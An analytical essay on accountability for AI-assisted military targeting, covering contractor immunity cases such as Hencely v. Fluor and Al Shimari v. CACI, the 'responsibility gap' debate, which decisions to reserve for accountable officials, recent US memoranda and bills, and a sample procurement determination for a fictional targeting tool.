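Battlefield preemption used to give contractors the broadest protection. In Saleh v. Titan (2009), the D.C. Circuit dismissed Iraqis' claims against contractors over Abu Ghraib. It held that state tort law could not apply to a contractor integrated into combat activities under military command. The Fourth Circuit adopted a similar rule and applied it even when a contractor had allegedly disobeyed the military.

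The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) ended that rule by six votes to three. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by Fluor's subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17, including Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had confronted him. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Its staff had let the man check out tools he didn't need, which he used to build the bomb, and had left him without an escort for nearly an hour. Hencely sued under South Carolina law. The Court allowed the suit because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the alleged negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the decision also overrides the tests used in the D.C. and Third Circuits.

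Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the trial would involve the military's own choices. Fluor planned to blame the Army for admitting a former Taliban member to the base, so its lawyers might question commanders and demand sensitive documents. That risk would be at least as great in a trial about targeting software.

If the clinic vendor's contract required official approval for every threshold change and it skipped that step, the vendor would be in much the same position as Fluor. But courts can still set state law aside when the conduct can reasonably be considered the military's own decision. The vendor would point to the officer who approved the strike. Those 40 seconds may be its best defense in court, even if they were too short to satisfy the 2011 policy letter.

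The families would face other obstacles that Hencely didn't. They might have to sue under foreign law, and they would probably lack an Army report naming the company at fault. The government could also assert the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit on that ground against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that former detainees accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The government, which wasn't a defendant, had intervened to ask for dismissal.

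Because of these defenses, the families may have nobody to sue if an official knowingly approves the lower threshold. The approval strengthens the vendor's case that it followed government orders, and the government remains immune. Officials should still approve thresholds, but approval alone won't compensate anyone.

### Eighteen years against CACI

The suit by former Abu Ghraib detainees against CACI, which supplied interrogators to the prison, came closest to making a security contractor pay.

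| Date | What happened in Al Shimari v. CACI |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Former detainees sue |
| 2011 | An appeals panel orders dismissal on the basis of battlefield preemption |
| 2012 | The full appeals court reopens the case |
| 2013–2016 | A trial judge dismisses it twice, and the appeals court revives it twice |
| April 2024 | The first jury cannot agree |
| November 2024 | A second jury awards three men $42 million |
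| March 2026 | The appeals court upholds the award |
| August 2026 | The same court reverses itself |
| November 2026 | The plaintiffs ask the Supreme Court to restore the award |

The three men argued that CACI's interrogators conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners, not that the interrogators beat them. CACI's staff formally answered to the Army, but the Fourth Circuit's March opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) described a "command vacuum" in which they directed military police. CACI's headquarters in Virginia received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did not step in. The jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. CACI said others had wrongly linked it to the "reckless actions" of military police for nearly two decades, Fortune (2024) reported.

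Much of the delay came from arguments over whether the case could proceed. In 2019, CACI appealed before trial because a judge had denied it derivative immunity. The appeals court dismissed that appeal for lack of jurisdiction, according to the opinion on FindLaw. CACI then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court didn't decline until 2021. The Menocal ruling should prevent delays from this kind of pretrial appeal.

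CACI escaped the verdict because of a case against Cisco, a technology vendor. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and arrest them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used to bring human rights cases in American courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco. Courts may not create new claims under that statute, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort* (2026), and a separate law on torture does not cover companies or people who only aid torture.

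The justices left room for three offenses recognized in the eighteenth century, including piracy. The CACI plaintiffs argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, but on August 28 the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument and ordered the case dismissed. The plaintiffs had long since dropped their ordinary tort claims, which Hencely might have helped. They contend that the case fits the exception in their petition to the Supreme Court, announced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

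CACI had also asked the United States to cover any judgment against it. The reversal made that claim moot, so the courts never settled whether the company or the government should pay.

The clinic's families would start in a weaker position than the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs did. The Alien Tort Statute is now almost useless to the families. They may also lack witnesses, because the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs could draw on the accounts of people who had worked in the prison, while the vendor's staff may not remember a routine update.

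### Contracts and Congress

The government has its own remedies against the vendor, but the families receive no money from them. It can demand a repair, withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future work. If the company lied about its test results to get paid, the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses.

A commercial purchase limits these remedies. Under the FAR's usual terms for commercial products, the vendor doesn't owe the government consequential damages for defects in software the government has accepted, unless a warranty provides otherwise. An other transaction agreement may provide even fewer remedies. An agency that depends on the platform may also hesitate to use its rights.

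Congress can go further because it isn't limited to the contract. Committees can subpoena records, question executives in closed session and cut a program's budget. But they can't convict anyone, and they depend on the majority's willingness to investigate its own administration. Months after the Minab strike, lawmakers were still waiting for the Pentagon's inquiry. Congress is most useful for changing the rules before the next strike, including the immunities that blocked the families' lawsuits.

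### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have suggested that nobody may deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine only if they can adequately predict and control it. A machine that learns may follow rules its makers didn't write and its operators can't foresee, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap".

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow assumed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. If a weapon picks its own targets, Sparrow argued, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned that it would sometimes choose badly, or a commander who doesn't control its choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

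One reply is that commanders already take responsibility for risks they can't control precisely. An officer who fires artillery near a village answers for a shell that lands off target. Sparrow thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as a machine grew more autonomous. But a commander who knows that a model gets one building in fifty wrong can decide whether that error rate is acceptable near a clinic, even without being able to predict each mistake.

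Other replies spread the responsibility more widely. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers share it with the commanders who decide how and where to use a weapon. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016 that officials set a reliability standard for weapons, as they do for bridges. The maker is to blame if the weapon falls short of the standard, the user if they operate it outside its approved conditions, and the officials if they set the standard too low. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, the state itself also answers for violations by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation, though individuals can rarely enforce this in court.

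These replies are convincing for the clinic. People brought the model into the war and lowered its threshold, and a person approved the strike. The greater danger may be that everyone blames that person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An officer with 40 seconds to decide and no access to the threshold fits that description well.

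Even with open courts and complete records, there could be wrong decisions for which nobody is morally to blame. This might be the case if the vendor had tested its update thoroughly, the officer had studied the video for half an hour, and the clinic still looked exactly like a command post. The same is true when human analysts make a reasonable mistake.

In the clinic case as described, the vendor lowered a threshold without adequate checks and a commander allowed 40-second reviews, yet immunities may protect them both. Congress could close this legal gap, but better technology won't.

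A lack of evidence can look like either problem. In 2017 FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta and held a family at gunpoint. The agent leading the raid blamed his personal GPS device, but nobody could check it because he had thrown it away. In 2025 the Supreme Court revived the family's suit but left open whether the discretionary-function exception would defeat it. If the clinic vendor has overwritten its old model, investigators will likewise have an explanation they can't test.

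### What has to be in place beforehand

Before the agency uses the model, it should name the official who accepted the model for this kind of target, the official who approved its current threshold, and the officer who approves each strike, so that someone can answer for a wrong decision later. Each of them needs the power to refuse, or they will be blamed for decisions they could not stop.

The log for each recommendation should contain the images, the score, the threshold, the model version, what the screen displayed and how long the officer looked at it. The FAR has generally required contractors to keep records for only three years after final payment, but the second Abu Ghraib jury reached its verdict about 21 years after the abuse. An agency should therefore keep the records of any strike that may have harmed civilians until all inquiries and suits are over, and store a copy where the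 vendor can't alter it.

The agency also needs to keep every model version it has used, along with its settings and supporting software. Investigators could then run the clinic's images at both thresholds and see whether the update changed the result. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract must bar the vendor from deleting old versions when it releases new ones. Audit rights should extend to the integrator and the model's developer, since either may hold the missing record, and should allow investigators with security clearance to question the engineers.

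Finally, the parties should agree on who pays. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices after Hencely. Some will presumably want the government to agree to cover their losses, which federal law already allows for unusually hazardous work. A sensible rule would make the government pay for losses caused by what it ordered or knowingly approved, and the vendor pay for those caused by unapproved changes, concealed test results and departures from the contract.

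That rule divides the cost only if the families have a claim. Congress could let them claim against the government, which could then recover the vendor's share. Congress tried part of this for atomic weapons tests by redirecting suits against contractors to the United States. Courts then rejected claims under the discretionary-function exception, and in 1990 Congress had to create a separate compensation program. A similar law for AI would have to waive the exceptions that would defeat the families' claims.

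## Setting the limits in law and contracts

Lawsuits and inquiries come after a wrong strike or a wrong listing, but a government can also specify in advance which decisions no vendor or model may make. Whether such a limit should be absolute depends on the reason for it, because some reasons would no longer apply if models became good enough.

### Reasons for an absolute limit

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argued in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) that some acts count as acts of the state only if a public official performs them. If a citizen locks a convicted murderer in a basement for the exact length of the sentence, the murderer suffers, but the state has not punished anyone. In their view, people who act for the state must defer to its judgment about the public interest. That requires a shared practice in which elected leaders can guide officials and step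 in at any point. A contractor owes the government only what the contract requires, and uses private judgment for whatever the contract doesn't cover.

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher, draws on Kant to reach a similar conclusion in *The Privatized State* (2020). She argues that states exist so that no private person's judgment alone determines other people's rights. Legislators can authorize a contractor in general terms, but not judgments they don't foresee. A contractor with wide discretion therefore determines people's rights by private judgment, even if voters approve of the contract and the results are good.

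Most lawyers give more practical reasons. In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), Paul Verkuil argued that the Constitution limits delegation. He also emphasized that contractors escape many of the duties that bind officials, and that agencies lose the skill to supervise contractors. These practical concerns depend on facts that can change. An agency could hire more supervisors, and Congress could extend officials' duties to contractors.

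The legitimacy arguments have a weakness: they depend heavily on who employs the person doing the job. The law professor Alexander Volokh has argued that the difference between employees and contractors matters little morally, because both are private people whom the government pays to do a job. For example, Blackwater's guards, who were contractors, don't seem to belong in a different moral category from the Marines at Haditha.

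The arguments also apply unevenly to AI. Cordelli's is strong against a vendor that sets a threat threshold, since the vendor is making a private judgment about whom the government will investigate. It is much weaker against a model that the Air Force built and runs, because the model has no private interests. Dorfman and Harel's argument may exclude that model too, because a program can follow instructions but can't take part in a practice of giving reasons and answering for them. A skeptic would reply that a program that follows instructions exactly is more deferential than any human official could be.

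### If models become more reliable than officials

Suppose that officers reviewing 1,000 buildings proposed as targets would approve 20 that are not military targets, and that a future model would approve only one. Letting officers decide alone would then mean hitting 19 more wrong buildings. Anyone who cites legitimacy to defend an absolute limit seems to be asking civilians to die for it.

The government can require both the officer's approval and the model's check before a strike. At most one wrong building would then be struck, because the model's check would block the rest. Better models are a reason to make that check compulsory, but not by themselves a reason to remove the officer. Requiring both would cause some delay, and some valid targets would be missed.

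This works because failing to fire is usually a safer mistake than firing wrongly, and the same goes for arresting someone or putting them on a watchlist. But when a missile is heading for a ship, waiting for a second approval could kill the crew. Threat rankings are also an exception, because ignoring a lead is itself a risk. Officials can't approve each rank, so they have to control the ranking's weights and cut-off instead.

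Some limits on what a model may decide are needed however accurate models become. A model can be reliable only on questions that have right answers, such as whether a building is a clinic. Nobody can score a model on whether four expected civilian deaths are excessive, or on how much worse a school attack is than an assault, until someone has chosen the standard. If the model chose the standard, its answers would be tested only against its own judgment.

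The limit on vendors also still applies when a model is very accurate, but for a different reason. The vendor still has a product to sell and can still change a threshold.

Limits that rest only on error rates are temporary. If software became clearly better than people at telling a pipe from a rocket launcher, it would be hard to defend a rule requiring a person to make that identification unaided. Officials also make mistakes, and a law that ignored this would preserve a procedure even when it harmed the people it was meant to protect.

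### Decisions to reserve

The first part of a schedule covers decisions that only a named, accountable official may make.

| Decision | The bar applies to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using a nuclear weapon, or choosing its target | Vendors and models | The harm is irreversible, and there are no real cases to test a model on |
| Approving a lethal strike on people | Vendors and models | Someone has to weigh lives, and holding fire is usually the safer mistake |
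| Setting rules of engagement | Vendors and models | These are value judgments, and there is rarely a rush |
| Final watchlisting | Vendors and models | Most people whom software flags are innocent, and few can answer the evidence |
| Arrest and detention | Vendors and models | The state is using force on a person, and a court may ask the official why |
| Setting threat priorities | Vendors and models | The weights compare one harm with another |

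On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. One good guess doesn't prove that people are reliable in such moments, but anyone who wanted to replace Petrov with a model would need evidence that the model was better. Such evidence is scarce because countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in 1945. Simulations can't provide it, because their makers have to guess what a real attack would look like.

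Of these decisions, arrest has the clearest record of what happens without a limit. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, for stealing watches after facial recognition matched his driving-licence photo to blurry security video. They held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone and must also have independent evidence. An official needs the same kind of evidence before listing a person whom a model has flagged.

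Both bars are permanent for rules of engagement and threat priorities, because better software doesn't turn a value judgment into a factual one. As models improve, the government could rely on them more for the factual part of decisions about strikes, listings and arrests, and eventually require their agreement, but an official would still make the decision.

The most common objection is that rivals will move faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) describes competitors that use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy memo, which declared that "speed wins".

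How much the limit slows an attack depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a target file once took eight hours to prepare and half an hour to approve. If software cuts the preparation to ten minutes and approval by an officer still takes half an hour, the total falls from 510 minutes to 40. A rival that skips the review needs only ten. For a fixed target such as a warehouse, the extra 30 minutes hardly matter, and a command that wants more strikes per day can add reviewers working in parallel. The delay matters a great deal for a rocket launcher that drives away after 15 minutes. A commander can recover some of that time by approving in advance attacks on a known type of launcher in a defined area, but some launchers will still get away.

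Rivals may also accept some limits. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Inspecting a missile can't show whether a person controls that decision, so the promise is worth less than an arms control treaty with inspections. Still, neither country gains much if the other's software might start a war by mistake.

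### Work that needs conditions, and work that doesn't

The second part of the schedule covers work that vendors or models may do if officials set the limits. For this work, the bar on vendors often differs from the bar on models.

| Work | The bar applies to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing nominations of targets or people | Neither, if an official judges the evidence and signs | A draft is advice only while someone can reject it |
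| Scoring people, places or leads | Neither, but vendors may not change a threshold alone | A score is useful for finding cases and poor as proof |
| Judging a stranger's intentions from video | Models, for now | An officer can ask an analyst what the judgment rests on |
| Shooting down missiles near a ship or base | Vendors | Combat is reserved, but no person is fast enough |
| Isolating computers on the agency's own network | Neither, within set limits | Most mistakes are easy to reverse |

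Missile defense shows why a law should specify which kind of delegation it forbids. A ban on all delegation would leave a ship undefended, but a rule that permitted automation without further limits might let a company's staff operate the ship's gun.

By contrast, an agency may let a contractor's analyst judge intentions but not a model, because an officer can question the analyst but can't count on the model to explain its answer accurately. The bar on models rests on current evidence, so an agency should drop it if tests on its own cases show that a model does better than its analysts.

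The third part lists work that agencies can delegate freely:

- Translation and transcription. Most of the material leads nowhere, and anyone who knows the language can check the rest against the original.
- Routine matching, such as finding duplicate records or comparing names and birth dates under rules an official has set. The rules leave little discretion, and doubtful matches go to a person.

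Vendors and models can both do this work freely, except where someone relies on the output to make a reserved decision. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post showing him leaning against a bulldozer. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the newspaper *Haaretz*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police released him after a few hours. It was reasonable to let software translate thousands of posts, but someone who reads Arabic should have checked this one before police arrested him.

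### How the rules in force compare

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the closest thing American policy has had to such a schedule, a framework for AI in national security that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 and lasted less than two years. It forbade agencies to remove people from the steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, or to let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties only after rigorous testing and under the oversight of trained staff who were accountable for the estimates. Software that classified people as suspected terrorists counted as high-impact and needed extra safeguards. These limits applied no matter who had built the model.

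On June 5, 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. NSPM-11 gave agencies 90 days to write a replacement governance policy and a classified annex. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

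NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year. For models, the memorandum requires reliability and testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders accountable, but it doesn't list decisions that a model may not make.

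The approval requirement would have covered the clinic vendor's routine change of threshold if someone had considered the change material, a word the memorandum doesn't define. But the memorandum leaves open most of the argument over the uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that a line against unlawful surveillance exists but that nobody has settled who has the authority to draw it. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

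Two memorandums that OMB issued in April 2025 cover civilian work. M-25-21 contains the high-impact rules that DHS applied, or declined to apply, to its tools. M-25-22, on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It also restricts vendors from training commercial models on the government's non-public data. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, which include classified and military systems. A tool that sorts tips for immigration officers may therefore need safeguards that a tool proposing air strikes does not. However, NSPM-11 calls for the new security policy to be as consistent with M-25-21 as possible.

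Congress has mostly passed only limited restrictions on delegating security decisions to AI. The defense authorization act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it attached no penalty. The policy concerns only carrying out the decision, so a model could still be used to inform the president that an attack is under way.

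The act for 2026 added procedures. Under section 1061, the Defense Department must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive on autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, another section requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety and fairness of its AI. Section 1533 requires the department to design a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool for a staff of 40 would not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

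### Bills and international talks

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The same month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft as drawing mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

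| Subject | Gillibrand's bill | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in choosing targets, launching or detonating | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate |
| Lethal force | Senior approval of the software, and a named decision-maker | Human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected targets |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, with exceptions mainly for defense | Allowed, with reviews and testing |
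| Scoring or listing people in the United States | Banned for the Defense Department, with exceptions | Less specific than other Democrats' bills |

Gillibrand's bill would extend senior review to platforms like Maven, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover. The bill treats AI that supports lethal targeting as "high-consequence". An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to determine in writing that the department had tested the AI, documented how it fails, and prepared logs and a fallback. The department would notify Congress 15 days before first using that category of AI.

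The bill also comes close to the standard of effective approval. The accountable official must have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the system, as well as training in how it fails. The bill is weaker on evidence, because officials get the information behind a recommendation only "to the extent technically feasible". A vendor could cite that phrase to justify showing only a score.

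The bill differs from the schedule in two ways. Its ban on autonomous weapons seems too strict, because it would apparently cover a drone like Israel's Harpy even where an officer had good evidence that every radar in the area was military. Its limits on watchlists apply only to the Defense Department, so they would not cover the FBI's Threat Screening Center or ICE, which affect far more people inside the country.

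The committee's draft is friendlier to the Pentagon and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its useful additions include a repository of failures and near misses. But Liang notes that the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposes to cut by two-thirds.

The House committee's version is simpler. It gives the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures for identifying the commanders who authorize, supervise and end a use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee also proposed a program for reporting AI incidents. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill to protest the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Later that month the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams,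 *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The final wording depends on what the two chambers agree on.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The convention's group of experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement. Many states want to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately predict or control, and to regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would match the schedule's entry on lethal strikes. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia voting against. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

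If the talks produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would apply to a model whether a company or an army had built it, but it would probably not cover software that only recommends targets. The American rule on inherently governmental functions can cover recommendations, but only when a contractor is involved.

### Putting the list in a statute

One sentence in a later memorandum removed the 2024 framework, which shows how little protection an executive policy gives. Contract terms are no more durable. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a vendor's limits can't constrain the government, which can buy from someone else, and that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. The argument is not partisan. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a future president who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support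 asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Daniel Castro, in an article summarized by ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), similarly wants Congress to set the boundaries and the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control and auditing.

A statute can become outdated, though. A 2016 law about "neural networks that label images" would not have covered chatbots. Congress can avoid much of this problem by naming decisions rather than technologies. For example, "placing a person on the No Fly List" will mean the same thing in ten years. Standards for error rates, review times and test methods change faster, so the law can require an agency to set and publish them, and a contract can apply them to one product.

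Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which detailed rules on autonomous weapons would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed them. That would force a review, but Congress often fails to act, which would favor whoever benefits from the rules lapsing. Expiry makes little sense for the permanent entries. For the entries that rest on error rates, a better rule would keep the limit in force and require the agency to send Congress new test results every two years, so that lifting the limit would take a vote and some evidence.

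Emergencies need exceptions. The law that bars contract interrogators allows a 60-day waiver. In extraordinary circumstances, Gillibrand's bill would let the department notify Congress up to 48 hours after it first uses a high-consequence system. These exceptions change the timing or the paperwork. In a crisis, an official might reasonably approve shorter testing for a new model through a written exception that expires after 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues propose that the department report again when a waiver outlasts its expected length, which would stop a 30-day exception from becoming permanent without notice.

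Exceptions should not let a vendor or a model make a reserved decision. If an attack cuts a unit off from headquarters, authority can pass to the next officer, as it does when a commander is killed. Machines should act without fresh approval only if an official has already switched them on, and only within set limits.

### A written determination for a target-nomination tool

The FAR requires a written determination about reserved work only for service contracts, but nothing stops an agency from writing one for software. Suppose a military command wants to license Gridmark, a fictional tool from a fictional company called Harrow Systems. The determination could fit on a page:

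> **Determination on inherently governmental functions: Gridmark**
>
> 1. *Purchase.* The command will license Gridmark for one year. The software compares imagery with intelligence reports, scores sites from 0 to 1, and drafts a nomination file for each site that scores above 0.9. Two Harrow engineers will maintain it.
> 2. *Work that officers keep.* Only an officer may nominate a site, certify it as a military objective, judge the expected civilian harm or approve a strike. Harrow's engineers may not advise on individual targets.
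> 3. *Work that Gridmark may do.* Scoring sites and drafting files are closely associated with reserved functions. They remain advice as long as officers can reject them.
> 4. *Settings.* The chief of targeting has approved the 0.9 threshold and the definition of each type of site. Harrow may not change them.
> 5. *Evidence that officers can reject a file.* Twelve trained reviewers spend 30 minutes on each file. They see the images, the date of each image and one source that Gridmark did not use. In a test with 40 planted errors, they caught 37 at 240 files a day and 26 at 400. The limit is 240.
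> 6. *Known weaknesses.* In testing, Gridmark mistook 3 of 100 clinics for command posts. Reviewers must check every suspected command post against the current list of medical sites.
> 7. *Fallback.* Without Gridmark, staff can prepare 25 files a day. They last did so on May 4.
> 8. *Finding.* On these facts, Harrow will perform no inherently governmental function. The finding lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the command exceeds 240 files a day, reviewers catch fewer than 34 of 40 planted errors, or Harrow changes the model without approval.
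>
> *Signed by the requirements official and by a test officer from outside the command.*

The limit is 240 because each of the twelve reviewers can get through 20 files in a shift. If a war begins and Gridmark drafts 900 files on the first day, the command has to leave 660 waiting, bring in more reviewers, or admit in writing that the finding no longer holds. Each is better than approving all 900 with the same twelve reviewers and still calling the software advisory.

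A determination that includes test numbers can still mislead. Catching 37 of 40 planted errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80 to 98 percent, and the office that wants the tool has a reason to plant easy errors. The second signature therefore comes from someone outside that office. An auditor can still check the numbers, unlike a promise that "a human remains in the loop."

### Conditions for the contract

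The determination depends on four conditions, and the first binds the agency more than the vendor. The command needs its own people who can test Gridmark and tell when Harrow is wrong. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) conclude in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that states' legal and policy commitments require "independent capacity to test supplier claims". Gledhill (2025) warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that Congress's defense bill that year would roll back requirements for testing and for data on what products really cost. A contract can protect the command's expertise by barring it from extending the licence for another year if it has fewer than three employees who can run the tests.

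Audit access should cover Harrow's test results, including those from tests that went badly, as well as the logs and old versions that investigators would need after a wrong strike. Vendors will object that this exposes trade secrets, but letting cleared auditors inspect the material at the company's premises can address most of that concern. Rules for reporting incidents could follow Gillibrand's bill, which would require contractors to report a theft of model weights or tampering with training data within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days.

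Harrow should also give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, and the command should define what counts as material. A workable definition is any change that moves more than 1 in 100 of the command's reference cases across the 0.9 threshold. The Lieber Institute article on procurement would go further and bind the manufacturer to repeated legal reviews and to making the changes they require. Security fixes can't wait 30 days, so Harrow could install them at once if it reran the reference cases within a day and the command could return to the old version. The drawback of requiring notice is that a command that is slow to test updates may spend months with a model that doesn't recognize a new enemy vehicle.

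The last condition is a fallback that staff have already used. A second vendor's model helps if Harrow goes bankrupt or the government bans it, but not if the shared platform fails. The command should therefore switch Gridmark off for a day every three months and prepare files by hand. The drill would also show whether analysts are losing their skills, a concern the Senate committee's draft raises in ordering a study of how AI affects them. Because staff can prepare only 25 files a day by hand, compared with 240 using Gridmark, the command also has to decide in advance which targets come first.

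These conditions will raise the price, and some companies won't bid. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that governments publish their requirements, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that suppliers can design for them instead of paying to add them later. The Lieber Institute article proposes making compliance with the law of war a condition of entry and awarding extra points for features such as auditability. A company that had already built good logging would then have an advantage over a cheaper rival that hadn't.
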